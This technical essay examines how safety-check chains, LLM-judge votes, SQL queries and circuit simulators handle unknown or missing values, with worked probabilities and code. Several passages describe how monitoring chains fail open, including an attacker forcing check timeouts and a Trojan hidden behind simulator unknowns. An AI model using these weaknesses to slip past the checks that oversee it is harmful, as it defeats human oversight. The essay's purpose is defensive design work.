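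When checks run in parallel, the result no longer depends on their written order, but it can depend on their speed. If the program stops at the first error or fail, the same email gets "unknown" when A's error arrives first and "fail" when B's fail does. *A Logical 3-valued Semantics for Nondeterministic Choice* (Aldini, Mezzina and colleagues, 2026) defines an "or" with this behaviour, in which true combined with an error may come out as either true or an error. This is a reasonable model of concurrent programs in general, but a safety chain needs a stricter rule. After an error, the program has to keep waiting for a possible fail until the remaining checks have answered or timed out.

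### Learning more must not reverse a verdict

In strong Kleene, weak Kleene and left-to-right logic, replacing an unknown input with a pass or a fail may settle an unknown result but never changes a settled one. Mathematicians call this property *monotonicity*. Benson, Komarath and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity and Query Complexity under Uncertainty*, express it using an ordering in which unknown ranks below both 0 and 1, and neither of those ranks above the other. Raising an input in this ordering must either raise the output or leave it unchanged. Of all the monotonic rules that agree with ordinary logic on known inputs, the one that tries every replacement for the unknowns settles the most cases. The strong Kleene tables apply that rule to a single AND, OR or NOT, which is the main argument for preferring them.

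"Treat unknown as pass" is not monotone. Suppose A's server takes 2.3 seconds to answer and the firm's code gives up after two. The code records a pass and sends the email, then receives A's verdict of "harmful". The new information changes the chain's verdict from pass to fail. "Treat unknown as fail" is not monotone either, because a late "harmless" would change a fail to a pass. But the firm can correct that fail by sending the email late, whereas it can't recall an email it has already sent.

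The chain eventually needs a conversion of this kind, but the tables can't provide it. Ikenmeyer and colleagues note that no circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates can output 1 for an unknown input and 0 for both known ones. Ordinary software can, because it can test for the unknown value directly, but each such test can break monotonicity. If the firm's code has only one, after it has combined all the verdicts, then everything before the test stays monotone and the decision can be logged in one place. A monotone chain can also act early, because once the combined verdict is a pass or a fail, no outstanding answer can change it.

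*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) also relies on monotonicity, in a program that reads an agent's source code and works out what each of its tools could do, such as leak a password. Every yes-or-no property starts as UNKNOWN. When the program combines its findings about the separate tools, a value may move to YES or NO but never changes after that, so the analysis is certain to end and no later result can contradict an earlier one. Code that the program cannot resolve stays UNKNOWN and does not count as safe. The results can still be wrong, because a language model supplies the judgments that the code alone doesn't settle, and its wrong answers would persist too.

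Some well-known three-valued logics lack the property. Suppose that both halves of the rule "if the recipient is an outsider, the email is encrypted" are unknown. Kleene's tables make the rule unknown. In the logic that Jan Łukasiewicz published in 1920, "unknown implies unknown" is true, so the email passes. If the recipient then turns out to be an outsider and the email unencrypted, the pass becomes a fail. *A Completeness Proof for A Regular Predicate Logic with Undefined Truth Value* (2021) identifies the missing property as *regularity*, which requires a result that depends on an input to be unknown when that input is unknown.

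### How often a chain ends in unknown

Suppose that *n* checks must all pass and that they are independent, meaning that one check's verdict says nothing about another's. Check *i* passes with probability *p_i*, fails with probability *f_i* and is otherwise unknown. Under the strong tables the chain passes only if every check passes, so the chance of a pass is the product of the *p_i*. The chain fails if at least one check fails. Check *i* avoids a fail with probability 1 − *f_i*, so all of them avoid it with the product of those numbers, and the chance of a fail is one minus that product. What remains is the chance that no check fails and at least one is unknown:

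```
P(pass)    = p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_n
P(fail)    = 1 - (1 - f_1) × (1 - f_2) × ... × (1 - f_n)
P(unknown) = 1 - P(pass) - P(fail)
```

If five checks each pass 97% of emails, fail 1% and return unknown for 2%, the chain passes 0.97⁵, or 85.9%, of emails. It fails 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, and returns unknown for the remaining 9.2%. With twenty such checks, the unknown share would be 27%.

The chain lets through 95.1% of all emails if it fails open and 85.9% if it fails closed. The outcome also depends on the logic, as the next table shows for 10,000 emails. "Left to right" means that the chain stops at the first check that doesn't pass.

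| Logic | Pass | Fail | Unknown | Sent if the chain fails open | Sent if it fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Kleene | 8,587 | 490 | 923 | 9,510 | 8,587 |
| Left to right | 8,587 | 471 | 942 | 9,529 | 8,587 |
| Weak Kleene | 8,587 | 452 | 961 | 9,548 | 8,587 |

When the chain fails closed, all three methods send the same emails. When it fails open, the weak tables send 38 emails that one of the checks rejected, and left-to-right evaluation sends 19 that a later check would have rejected if it had run.

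Whether 923 unknowns are a serious problem depends on why the checks returned them. If unknowns are unrelated to harm, the checks that gave no verdict would have failed emails at the same rate as the others, and only about 10 of the 923 emails were unacceptable. Failing closed would then stop about 913 harmless emails to catch those 10, so failing open seems to do little harm. That assumption no longer holds if an attacker can make a check time out. The formulas also assume that checks are independent, but checks that share a server tend to return unknown together.

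### Votes with missing members

Some chains block only when several checks object. Call a fail vote a *flag*, and suppose the chain needs *k* flags to block. If *f* checks have flagged the request and *u* are unknown, trying every replacement gives a simple rule:

```
if f >= k:       block
elif f + u < k:  pass
else:            unknown
```

As with the bounds for unreadable replies, the number of flags ranges from *f*, if every missing voter would have passed the request, to *f* + *u*, if every one would have flagged it. An extra flag can only push towards blocking, so the code only has to check these two extremes. AND and OR have the lowest and highest thresholds for blocking. AND requires every check to pass, so it blocks at one flag, while OR requires only one pass, so it blocks only if all the checks flag the request. The code can also use this rule to stop a vote early if it treats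 votes that haven't arrived yet as unknown.

Suppose five guards vote on a request and three flags are needed to block it. If two guards flag it, one passes it and two votes are missing, the verdict is unknown, because the missing votes could decide it either way. Code that ignores the missing votes will still return an answer, which depends on how the programmer wrote the threshold. "At least three flags" passes the request because there are only two, while "more than half of the votes cast" blocks it because two of three is a majority. The two conditions are equivalent when all five votes are present.

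The same rule gives the probability of each result. Suppose each of the five guards independently flags a certain kind of harmful request 70% of the time, misses it 20% of the time and returns nothing the other 10%. At least three guards flag the request in 83.7% of cases, so the vote blocks it. In 5.8% of cases, flags and unknowns together total fewer than three, so the vote passes it. The vote is unknown in the remaining 10.5%. Failing open therefore lets through 16.3% of these requests, and failing closed lets through 5.8%.

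Real guards would probably do worse, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families and found that it held about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) gives the formula for the effective number of votes as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges and 2.2 effective votes, *φ* is about 0.39. If the five guards in the example always returned the same verdict, they would pass 20% of the harmful requests outright instead of 5.8%.

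Missing votes can badly distort a measurement. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge whether computer-written feedback on students' faulty programs was valid. They used the votes to estimate what share of each feedback-writing model's comments was valid, and they had human labels for six of those models. About 9.7% of the votes were missing because fields in the judges' JSON were absent or didn't match. When a comment needed eight "valid" votes out of 14, the worst estimate was off by 14.8 percentage points. They then recovered some of the missing votes from the same replies, for instance by reading "incorrect" as "invalid". This cut the missing votes to 3.5% and the worst error to 4.8 points.

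Missing votes hardly affected another of their rules, under which four "invalid" votes are enough to reject a comment. After the repairs, its worst error was 2.8 points. With all 14 votes present, this rule is identical to one that requires eleven "valid" votes. The two rules differ when a comment has ten valid votes, three invalid and one missing. The veto rule accepts the comment and the approval rule rejects it, although the result should be unknown. In effect, the veto rule counts every missing vote as "valid". More than 92% of the comments were valid, so that guess was usually right, which probably explains much of the rule's robustness. A safety chain with the same rule would fail open, and it would do badly if its judges failed to vote mainly on harmful material.

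Code that drops votes can also treat ties as missing verdicts. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) considers four votes on which of two answers is better: one for the first answer, two ties and one unreadable reply. The most common verdict is a tie, but if the code removes both the ties and the unreadable reply, the first answer wins with one vote out of four. Only the unreadable reply was a missing verdict, so removing the ties overruled the two judges who cast them.

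Another option is to discard the whole case. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven judges decided whether pieces of program code were correct, and the study permanently dropped a piece if any judge's reply was unreadable. This rule applies weak Kleene logic to a vote, and it is wasteful because one missing vote usually can't change the majority. In the first round, the panel decided 98 of 600 cases by four votes to three. If one randomly chosen judge had not replied in each case, the other six would have tied in about 56 cases (9%) and reached a majority in the rest. Caution is justified in the four-to-three cases, the only ones where a missing vote could cause a tie, because the majority was right in 65.3% of them, compared with 85.5% of the others.

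### When the same unknown appears twice

The tables combine values without recording where each one came from. Let *p* be the statement "the recipient is an outsider". If *p* is unknown, the tables make "not *p*" unknown, and "*p* or not *p*" unknown as well. But the recipient is either an outsider or not, so "*p* or not *p*" is true. SQL databases use Kleene's tables and show the same effect. *No More Nulls!* (Wang, 2023) gives the example of a query for all rows where *x* equals *x*, which leaves out every row where *x* is missing.

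This can stop an email that satisfies the firm's policy. Suppose emails to outsiders must be encrypted and emails to colleagues must carry a confidentiality label:

```
ok = (outsider AND encrypted) OR (NOT outsider AND labelled)
```

An employee sends an encrypted, labelled email to "garage-partners". The mail software can't determine whether the list contains outsiders, so `outsider` is unknown. Each bracket is then unknown, and so is the whole rule. But the email passes whether `outsider` is true or false. Ikenmeyer and colleagues discuss this formula as a circuit that selects one of two inputs, and they call the needless unknown a *hazard*. Adding `OR (encrypted AND labelled)` to the formula turns this unknown into a pass and changes nothing when all the inputs are known. Circuit simulators have a related remedy. They evaluate both branches and compare the results.

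The tables can return unknown when the verdict is actually settled, but they never return a wrong pass or fail. If they return either one, every possible replacement of the unknowns gives that same verdict. The tables also agree with trying every replacement if each input appears only once or if the formula contains no NOT, so this error can't occur in a chain that requires every check to pass, or in a vote. It can occur only in a formula that uses the same unknown both directly and through a NOT.

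For formulas like that, a program can try every combination of passes and fails for the unknowns. With *u* unknowns there are 2^*u* combinations. The program only recalculates the formula and doesn't rerun any checks, so four unknowns take just 16 trivial calculations, but twenty take about a million and thirty more than a billion. Ikenmeyer and colleagues prove that finding out whether a circuit has a hazard is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast for large circuits. They also prove that a circuit without hazards sometimes needs exponentially more gates than the ordinary one. A firm with a few dozen policy conditions might use a solver, though the solver may also return "unknown".

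The exact method can also require more checks. Benson and colleagues count how many inputs a program has to look up to determine the result. For formulas in which an extra pass never makes the result worse, unknowns increase that number by at most a constant factor. But a selector that uses *n* yes-or-no questions to pick one of 2^*n* inputs needs *n* + 1 lookups when the answers are known, and up to 2^*n* + *n* when they are unknown. For example, a router that uses three questions to send an email to one of eight specialised checks normally runs just one of them. If none of the three questions has an answer, the firm may have to run all eight to be sure of the verdict.

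Trying every combination still misses links between inputs that the formula doesn't contain. If the firm's rule had used a separate input `colleague` in place of `NOT outsider`, the program would also try the combination in which the recipient is neither a colleague nor an outsider, and the rule would fail. Mustafa and colleagues avoid this by assuming that facts about one condition, such as the place of use, have no bearing on another, such as the purpose. They didn't try all combinations because that would have taken them outside the kind of logic in which a program can always reach an answer.

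Santra and colleagues keep such links by storing the reason for an unknown. In their example, one of an agent's tools saves a password-like token in shared memory, and another sends the contents of that memory to an outside server. Whether the sending tool leaks a secret depends on what the saving tool wrote. The program records this as a condition that names the tool and the memory, and attaches the same condition to every property that depends on it. If the program establishes that the token reaches the shared memory, all those properties become YES together. If a condition is never settled, the program replaces it with a plain UNKNOWN at the end, which loses the link.

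## SQL: the same unknown counts as false in a filter and as true in a constraint

Databases have had to deal with missing values for half a century. Most use SQL, a language in which programmers write *queries* to search tables and *constraints* to limit what a table may contain. SQL marks a missing value with `NULL`, which is different from zero or empty text.

If an email's recipient is missing, comparing it with a given address gives unknown. Even `NULL = NULL` is unknown, because two missing addresses may or may not be the same. To find missing values, a programmer has to write `recipient IS NULL`, which is always true or false. SQL combines unknowns by Kleene's tables. If the final result is unknown, a `WHERE` clause drops the row, because it keeps only rows whose condition is true, but a `CHECK` constraint accepts it, because it rejects only rows whose condition is false.

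| Condition | `WHERE` filter | `CHECK` constraint |
|---|---|---|
| true | keeps the row | accepts the row |
| false | drops the row | rejects the row |
| unknown | drops the row | accepts the row |

Neither rule produces a warning when it converts an unknown. SQL operations that compare whole sets of rows don't produce unknowns, because they treat two `NULL`s as the same value.

### Three queries, three answers

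Aref, Libkin and Martens (2026), in *Time to Move on*, show how these rules interact. They use three queries that all seem to look for the values in table R that don't occur in table S:

```
-- NOT IN
SELECT A FROM R WHERE A NOT IN (SELECT A FROM S);

-- NOT EXISTS
SELECT A FROM R
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM S WHERE R.A = S.A);

-- EXCEPT
SELECT A FROM R EXCEPT SELECT A FROM S;
```

The queries are equivalent if there are no missing values and R contains no duplicates. Now suppose R contains 1 and `NULL`, and S contains only `NULL`.

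The `NOT IN` query returns nothing. The database compares the 1 with the `NULL` in S and gets unknown. Applying `NOT` to unknown still gives unknown, so `WHERE` drops the row. The same happens to the `NULL` in R.

The `NOT EXISTS` query returns all of R. For the 1, the inner query searches S for an equal value. The comparison is again unknown, so the inner `WHERE` treats it as false and drops the only row of S. With no rows left, `EXISTS` is false and `NOT EXISTS` is true, so the outer query keeps the 1.

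The `EXCEPT` query returns only the 1. `EXCEPT` is a set operation, so it treats the two `NULL`s as equal and removes the one in R.

The right answer depends on what the `NULL` means. If it stands for a number in S that nobody recorded, that number could be 1, so only an empty result avoids a claim that may be false. If it means there is no number, 1 isn't in S and should be in the result.

Most users don't expect SQL's cautious answer to a `NOT IN` query. Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues (2022), in *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users*, surveyed 175 people who work with databases, about three quarters of them practitioners, and 94 completed the whole survey. For some queries, participants built the result they wanted to see. Only 15.4% chose SQL's answer for `NOT IN`, and the rest wanted more rows. For `NOT EXISTS`, 78.3% chose SQL's answer. One participant wrote that the difference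 between the two "does nail people in real life, fairly often".

### A blocklist with a missing address

Suppose a faulty import leaves one `NULL` among the addresses in check B's blocklist. The firm's programmers could have written the check in either of these ways:

```
-- allow: send only the emails that this query returns
SELECT id FROM outbox
WHERE recipient NOT IN (SELECT address FROM blocklist);

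-- flag: stop the emails that this query returns, send the rest
SELECT id FROM outbox
WHERE recipient IN (SELECT address FROM blocklist);
```

The allow query now returns nothing, so the firm can't write to anybody. The condition is false for recipients on the list and unknown for everyone else, because any other address might be the missing one.

The flag query still catches the recipients whose addresses are on the list. For everyone else the condition is unknown, so the query doesn't flag them and the firm sends the email. That is fine for nearly all of them, but not for the person whose address the import lost. The firm would notice the fault in the allow query within minutes but could miss the one in the flag query for years.

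To get the mail moving again, a programmer might rewrite the allow query with `NOT EXISTS`, which ignores the `NULL` in the list. But the new query also sends emails that the old one held because the recipient was missing. For example, it sends an email to "garage-partners" because the recipient is still `NULL` and matches nothing on the list.

| Situation | Allow if `NOT IN` | Allow if `NOT EXISTS` | Flag if `IN` |
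|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient is on the list | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Recipient isn't on the list, which is complete | sent | sent | sent |
| Recipient isn't on the list, which contains a `NULL` | stopped | sent | sent |
| Recipient is missing | stopped | sent | sent |

It is safer to treat the two gaps separately. If the blocklist's address column has the constraint `NOT NULL`, the database refuses the faulty import. The firm can then ask for the unresolved emails directly and hold them:

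```
SELECT id FROM outbox
WHERE (recipient IN (SELECT address FROM blocklist)) IS NULL;
```

### Constraints and totals that overlook a missing score

Suppose the firm also keeps a table of emails cleared for sending. Its `risk` column holds the score from check C and has the constraint `CHECK (risk <= 0.8)`. The database rejects a row with a score of 0.9 but accepts a row with no score, because `NULL <= 0.8` is unknown rather than false. An auditor who read only the constraint would conclude that every cleared email had scored 0.8 or less.

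The constraint `CHECK (risk < 0.2 AND risk > 0.8)` accepts `NULL` even though no number can satisfy it. Following Kleene's tables, SQL evaluates the two halves separately and gets unknown for both, so the whole condition is unknown. In a chain that fails closed, such a needless unknown only causes a delay, but here it lets the row in.

The manual of PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, warns that a check constraint doesn't keep missing values out and recommends adding `NOT NULL`. Samokhvalov (2020), in *Check constraints do not seem to be working!!!*, quoted that passage to a user who couldn't understand how rows with a missing value had got past two constraints. PostgreSQL once rejected such rows. Baccus and Lane, in *check contraints incorrectly reject "null"*, discussed this as a bug because it conflicted with the SQL standard and with Oracle's database.

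The standard's rule lets people store an incomplete record and fill in the rest later. This is useful for an address book but less suitable for a list of emails cleared for sending.

PostgreSQL applies the stricter rule in row-level security, which limits the rows each user may read or change. A policy can include a `WITH CHECK` condition for new rows, and if that condition is false or null, PostgreSQL rejects the row with an error. The condition `risk <= 0.8` therefore accepts a missing score in a `CHECK` constraint but rejects it in a `WITH CHECK` policy.

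Foreign keys, which are constraints that require a value to exist in another table, have the same gap. A firm might use one to make sure that every destructive action by an agent refers to a recorded approval. By default, the database would reject an invented approval number but accept an action with no approval number.

SQL's aggregate functions can also drop an unknown. `30 + NULL` is `NULL`, but `SUM` skips missing values, so the sum of a column containing 30 and `NULL` is 30. In the survey by Toussaint and colleagues, about a third of respondents would have preferred a different answer for `SUM`, compared with about a fifth for the plain addition. `MAX` also skips missing values and returns `NULL` only if all the values are missing. If C scores three attachments at 0.1, 0.2 and `NULL`, `MAX` returns 0.2 and the email passes, although nobody has assessed the third attachment.

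### Checking that the parts add up

*Ternary logic partitioning* gives database developers an easy way to find rows that disappear. Rigger and Su (2020) presented it in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* as a way to find logic bugs, in which the database software returns a wrong result without an error message. Testing for these bugs is hard because the tester has to know the right result. Comparing two databases doesn't help much, since their versions of SQL differ. According to the paper's slides, the makers of CockroachDB couldn't use PostgreSQL as a reference for that reason.

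Ternary logic partitioning needs no reference. The tester takes a query and any condition *p*, and splits the query into three:

```
SELECT * FROM outbox WHERE p
UNION ALL
SELECT * FROM outbox WHERE NOT p
UNION ALL
SELECT * FROM outbox WHERE p IS NULL;
```

For every row, *p* is true, false or unknown, so each row must appear in exactly one part. If the combined result differs from a plain `SELECT * FROM outbox`, the database has a bug. Two parts, one for true and one for false, would omit the rows where *p* is unknown. *A Formalisation of SQL with Nulls* (Ricciotti and Cheney, 2020) gives the example of `A = B OR A <> B`, which looks as if it must always be true but drops every row in which A or B is missing.

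The three parts are more complicated than the original query, so Rigger and Su expected them to be more likely to trigger faults. They found 175 bugs in widely used databases, including MySQL, SQLite and CockroachDB, and developers have fixed 125 of them. Of the 175, 77 were logic bugs and the rest were crashes and unexpected errors. In one case, MySQL failed to return a row in which two columns matched. In another, which a user reported to MySQL, the original query counted 25 rows, but the counts from the three parts added up to 2,525.

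Rigger (2022) reported that SQLancer, a testing tool that combines this method with others, had found more than 450 bugs. Researchers still compare against the method, for example in *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Logic Bugs in DBMS Inner Join Optimizations* (2026). Jaffray, who writes a database newsletter, likes such methods because they reduce most of the problem to generating good queries.

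The method tests the database software, not the user's query. The faulty allow query for the blocklist would pass the test because the emails it fails to return are all in the third part, "unknown". But a programmer who ran the three parts by hand would see almost the whole outbox there and know where to look for the fault.

A firm can apply the same sum to a safety chain. For each check, the passes, fails and unknowns must add up to the number of emails the check applied to. Suppose 10,000 emails went to outside recipients in a week, and B's log shows 9,650 passes, 120 fails and 180 unknowns. That makes 9,950, so 50 emails never received a verdict from B, perhaps because a new mail tool doesn't call it. A sum above 10,000 might mean that the log counts retried emails twice.

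The test is only useful if the numbers are independent. The total should come from a separate source, such as the mail server's records, and the firm has to count the unknowns directly, because calculating them by subtraction would make the sum come out right every time. Comparing the emails' ID numbers is better than comparing counts, because one lost email and one duplicate cancel out in a count. If the log stores a timeout as `NULL`, a report that counts `verdict = 'pass'` and `verdict <> 'pass'` leaves out every timeout.

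The counts can add up to the total even when some verdicts are wrong. Ternary logic partitioning misses a database bug that puts a row in the wrong part, and adding up a chain's counts likewise misses a check that records its timeouts as passes. To find that fault, the firm would have to cause some unknowns on purpose, for example by cutting A off from its server for 100 test emails and seeing whether A's count of unknowns rises by 100.

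### The case for two truth values

Some database researchers think SQL should never have had a third truth value. *SQL Nulls and Two-Valued Logic* (Libkin and Peterfreund, 2023) proposes that any comparison with `NULL` should be false. `WHERE` already turns unknown into false after evaluating the whole condition, whereas the proposal would do so for each comparison. This doesn't affect conditions that combine comparisons using only AND and OR, but a `NOT` would turn the early "false" into "true".

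One of their three main arguments is that programmers would lose nothing they can now express. Any query in either logic can be rewritten in the other so that it always returns the same result, and its length grows by at most a constant factor. Their proof covers the core of the language, including totals and recursive queries. Ricciotti and Cheney had already used a computer to check a proof of equal expressive power for a smaller part of SQL, without grouping or totals.

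Another argument is that the two logics rarely give different results. Libkin and Peterfreund examined the 121 queries in TPC-H and TPC-DS, two standard tests of database speed, and 120 met a condition that guarantees the same result in both logics. Aref and colleagues describe this as agreement on all queries but one. The logics may agree on that one too, because failing the condition doesn't prove a difference. But Libkin and Peterfreund point out that these queries were written by experienced programmers who knew how to avoid the traps, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary code.

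The last argument for two-valued logic is that users prefer it. Libkin and Peterfreund received 57 responses to a short survey, 81% of them from practitioners. Where two-valued and three-valued logic gave different results, respondents preferred the two-valued result by about 3 to 1. When asked whether certain pairs of queries should be equivalent, they sided with two-valued logic by 60% to 40%. On a foreign key with a missing value, they split almost evenly among two-valued logic, three-valued logic and "don't know". Overall, they preferred two-valued logic by about 2 to 1, a result Libkin and Peterfreund call preliminary.

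The proposal is controversial. Wang recalls sitting between the two sides of a passionate debate when Libkin and Peterfreund presented it. One objection is that neither `NULL = NULL` nor `NULL <> NULL` is true under the new rule, although they should be opposites. Libkin and Peterfreund have a variant in which `NULL = NULL` is true, but Wang isn't sure it avoids further complications.

Aref, Libkin and colleagues would go further and remove `NULL` from the query language. They argue that one marker can't represent all the kinds of missing information, and they cite 23 cases that Toussaint and colleagues identified. Those 23 cases are the different combinations that survey participants chose from five basic meanings, rather than 23 separate uses. More than 85% of participants thought that `NULL` could mean that a value doesn't apply, and more than 60% that nothing is known about it. Nearly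 40% chose a value that exists but is unknown, and nearly 35% chose dirty data or a bug. The least common choice was a known value that someone had left out.

For a safety check, the most important of these distinctions is between "not applicable" and "unknown". A `NULL` in B's recipient column could come from an internal note, which B should ignore, or from an email to "garage-partners", which it should hold. In 1990, Edgar Codd, who invented the database model SQL is based on, proposed separate markers for the two cases. His proposal required a fourth truth value and was never widely adopted.

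### Whether the argument applies to safety checks

The proof about expressive power depends on the `NULL`s staying in the tables. A programmer who uses two-valued logic can still test for them with `IS NULL` wherever the distinction matters. A safety chain often can't do this. If A's code returns "false" for "is this request harmful?" after a timeout, later checks can't distinguish that "false" from an ordinary one. The argument does apply to a chain that stores each check's original result and converts it only when deciding whether to send the email.

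The benchmark result is harder to apply to AI safety checks. The logics agree on the benchmark queries largely because the columns that matter can't contain `NULL`. A firm can require an address in every blocklist entry, but its servers can still time out. An attacker may also be able to cause unknowns, which isn't a concern in a speed benchmark.

As for the users' preferences, participants in both surveys judged ordinary tables, where a missing row is usually the worse error. With a blocklist, the extra rows are extra emails. Libkin and Peterfreund show what the two-valued `NOT IN` would look like in today's SQL. For check B, it comes to this:

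```
SELECT id FROM outbox
WHERE recipient IS NULL
   OR recipient NOT IN (SELECT address FROM blocklist
                        WHERE address IS NOT NULL);
```

The last line ignores gaps in the blocklist, which is what most users want. But `recipient IS NULL` allows every email whose recipient the firm doesn't know. The two-valued query would let the claim file go to "garage-partners" without a check, whereas the three-valued query would stop it.

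Two-valued logic also makes the outcome depend on small differences in wording. Suppose that the firm sends every email that a query returns, and that a timeout leaves the verdict as `NULL`:

| Condition for sending | Three-valued SQL | Two-valued SQL |
|---|---|---|
| `verdict = 'pass'` | stopped | stopped |
| `verdict <> 'fail'` | stopped | stopped |
| `NOT (verdict = 'fail')` | stopped | sent |

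Most programmers would consider the last two conditions identical, and in three-valued SQL they are. In two-valued SQL, including the variant where `NULL = NULL` is true, only the one with `NOT` allows the email to be sent. A firm that wants two-valued logic can avoid the problem by always requiring a pass rather than the absence of a fail.

Removing `NULL` altogether has a similar weakness. Aref and colleagues would split a table with gaps into several tables, one for each kind of information, and represent a missing value by leaving out its row. A chain could likewise store one row for each verdict a check returned. If every check timed out, there would be no rows, and the rule "send the email if no check has failed it" would send the email unchecked.

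To prevent that, the chain needs a separate record of which verdicts to expect. Wang's own design for a database without `NULL` includes a similar record. It splits a table into single columns but keeps a list of all the rows, so a row stays on record even if all its values are missing. The firm could similarly keep a table of the checks that apply to each email, and send the email only after finding a pass for every check listed.

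## Circuit simulation: what happens when a branch depends on an unknown

Requiring a pass from every listed check still leaves a gap, because the choice of check can depend on an unknown. Router C estimates an email's risk to choose between the deep and quick checks. If the estimate is missing, one of them still runs and returns an ordinary verdict, so the record looks complete. Engineers who simulate digital circuits have known about this problem for decades.

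### Why simulators have a third value

The wires of a digital circuit carry 0 or 1. Before a factory makes a chip, engineers describe the circuit in a language such as Verilog and test the description in a simulator. Verilog adds two values, Z for a wire that nothing drives and X for a bit that the simulator can't predict. Piper and Vimjam point out in *X-Propagation Woes* that X doesn't exist in real hardware.

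The most common source of X is a register (a small storage cell) without a reset. When the power comes on, the register holds a 0 or a 1, but nobody can predict which. Designers leave out some resets to save space and wiring. Sutherland's *I'm Still In Love With My X!* lists eleven sources of X, including inputs accidentally left unconnected and blocks that power back up after a power-saving shutdown. Reading past the end of a list also produces X, whereas many programming languages would stop with an error.

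Without X, engineers would have to simulate every combination of starting values. Greene (2014), in *Catching X-propagation related issues at RTL*, puts this at 2^*n* runs for *n* registers. One run with X can stand for all of them if the simulator handles X correctly at every step, which Verilog's rules don't guarantee.

### X-optimism: the unknown takes the `else` branch

In Verilog, a choice between two inputs can look like this:

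```
if (sel) y = a;
else     y = b;
```

The simulator runs the first branch only if `sel` is definitely true. If `sel` is X, it runs the second branch and sets `y` to `b`. Later steps receive an ordinary 0 or 1, although the real circuit might have chosen `a`. *X-optimism* is when a simulation turns an unknown input into a definite output that the real circuit may not give.

Sutherland gives the example of a program counter, the part of a processor that keeps track of the next instruction. It normally counts up, but it can also load a new value, depending on a control input. The designer needs only the counting and leaves the load control unconnected. The simulator treats the control as unknown and takes the `else` branch, which happens to contain the counting, so the test passes. On the chip, the unconnected input may act as "load", and the counter then loads a random value at every clock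 tick.

Zhao, Yan and Feng describe two cases from the chip company Broadcom in *Practical Approach Using a Formal App to Detect X-Optimism-Related RTL Bugs*. One concerned a controller that puts the four cores of a processor to sleep and wakes them. The team had already run extensive random tests when an analysis of the reset showed that four registers were unknown for one clock cycle after it. One of them fed an `if`, and in simulation the X always kept the controller in its starting state. On a chip, the controller could have jumped to one of two other states that the designers did not intend. The team caught the bug before the chip went to the factory.

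The other bug was in an audio module whose 16 channels had worked in earlier chips. The designers added a 17th channel for debugging and extended the old tests to cover it, and all the tests passed. Months into testing the finished chip, the team found that the system hung whenever it used the new channel. The channel number could wrongly become 17, although the list of requests ended at entry 16. In simulation, reading entry 17 gave X, so the module took the `else` branch and returned to its idle state. The real module could keep waiting on a request that didn't exist. A new version of the chip would have been expensive, so Broadcom disabled the channel in software.

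An attacker can also exploit X-optimism. *Qihe* (2026), which presents a framework for analysing Verilog code without running it, reports finding a hardware Trojan (a malicious circuit hidden in a design) behind an `if` whose condition is X in simulation. The X came from a ready-made arithmetic block in another module, set up so that its overflow signal was unknown. Simulation is therefore unlikely to reveal the Trojan, but it can still activate in the finished chip.

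### X-pessimism: false unknowns and their cost

The opposite error occurs when engineers simulate the same choice as individual gates:

```
y = (a AND sel) OR (b AND NOT sel)
```

This formula has the same form as the earlier rule on encrypted and labelled emails, and the same flaw. If `a` and `b` are both 1 and `sel` is X, `y` comes out as X, although the real circuit outputs 1 whichever input it selects. This is *X-pessimism*: the simulation reports an unknown where the real circuit would give a definite value. Sutherland compares the results for all four pairs of inputs when `sel` is X:

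| `a` | `b` | Verilog `if` | Gates | Real circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | X | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | X | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |

The `if` is misleading in the two middle rows, and the gates are too cautious in the last one.

Some false Xs never disappear. A simple circuit for halving the speed of a clock is a register that loads the opposite of its own value at every tick. The real register starts at 0 or 1 and alternates from then on. In simulation it starts at X, and because the opposite of X is X, it stays at X and can keep every part of the circuit that depends on it at X too.

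Engineers can lose a lot of time dealing with Xs. Narain (2018), in *Prakash leaks SimFix X-pessimism tool replying to Dan Joyce GLS*, quotes an engineer whose gate-level tests were full of them. A colleague replaced the Xs with random values, but one of those values switched on an oscillator and the tests hung. After the team fixed that, half the tests failed. They spent weeks on the failures, then gave up and sent the design to the factory, and the chip worked. Narain, whose company sells a tool against X-pessimism, writes that it is very common for more than 90% of a design's nodes to be vulnerable to it. That figure counts nodes where a false X could arise, so it doesn't measure how many Xs are false in practice.

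Authors define "pessimism" and "optimism" differently. *The Dangers of Living with an X* (Turpin, 2003) uses "pessimism" for unnecessary Xs and "optimism" for following one branch where the simulator should consider several. Zhao and colleagues also reserve the terms for errors. Sutherland counts any conversion of an X into a 0 or 1 as optimism, even when it is correct. Under his definition, the strong Kleene tables are optimistic when they combine a fail with an unknown and return a fail. Sutherland considers this kind of optimism essential because some simulated circuits could never reset without it. The meaning of advice to "remove X-optimism" therefore depends on which definition the writer uses.

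### Running both branches and merging the results

Greene, an engineer at the software company Synopsys, describes an option in its simulator that follows both branches when a condition is X. The simulator keeps any value the branches agree on and records X where they differ. Synopsys calls this *T-merge*. For the four rows of the table it gives 0, X, X and 1, which matches the real circuit. A stricter option, *X-merge*, always records X, even where the branches agree.

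After the audio bug, Zhao and colleagues reran the tests of the new channel with merging on, and the tests failed, as they should have before production. But merging can also break simulations that relied on optimism. A reset signal often starts as X and then goes to 0. Verilog's ordinary rules count that as a falling edge, which triggers the reset. With merging, the simulator also covers the case where the signal was 0 all along, so some registers stay at X. Greene therefore has users choose which parts of a design to merge.

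A simulator can safely follow both branches only if neither does anything irreversible. Sutherland discusses a proposal by Cummings that the simulator ignore commands in either branch, such as printing a message, while the condition is unknown. A safety chain can likewise run two checks on the same email, but it can't both send the email and hold it.

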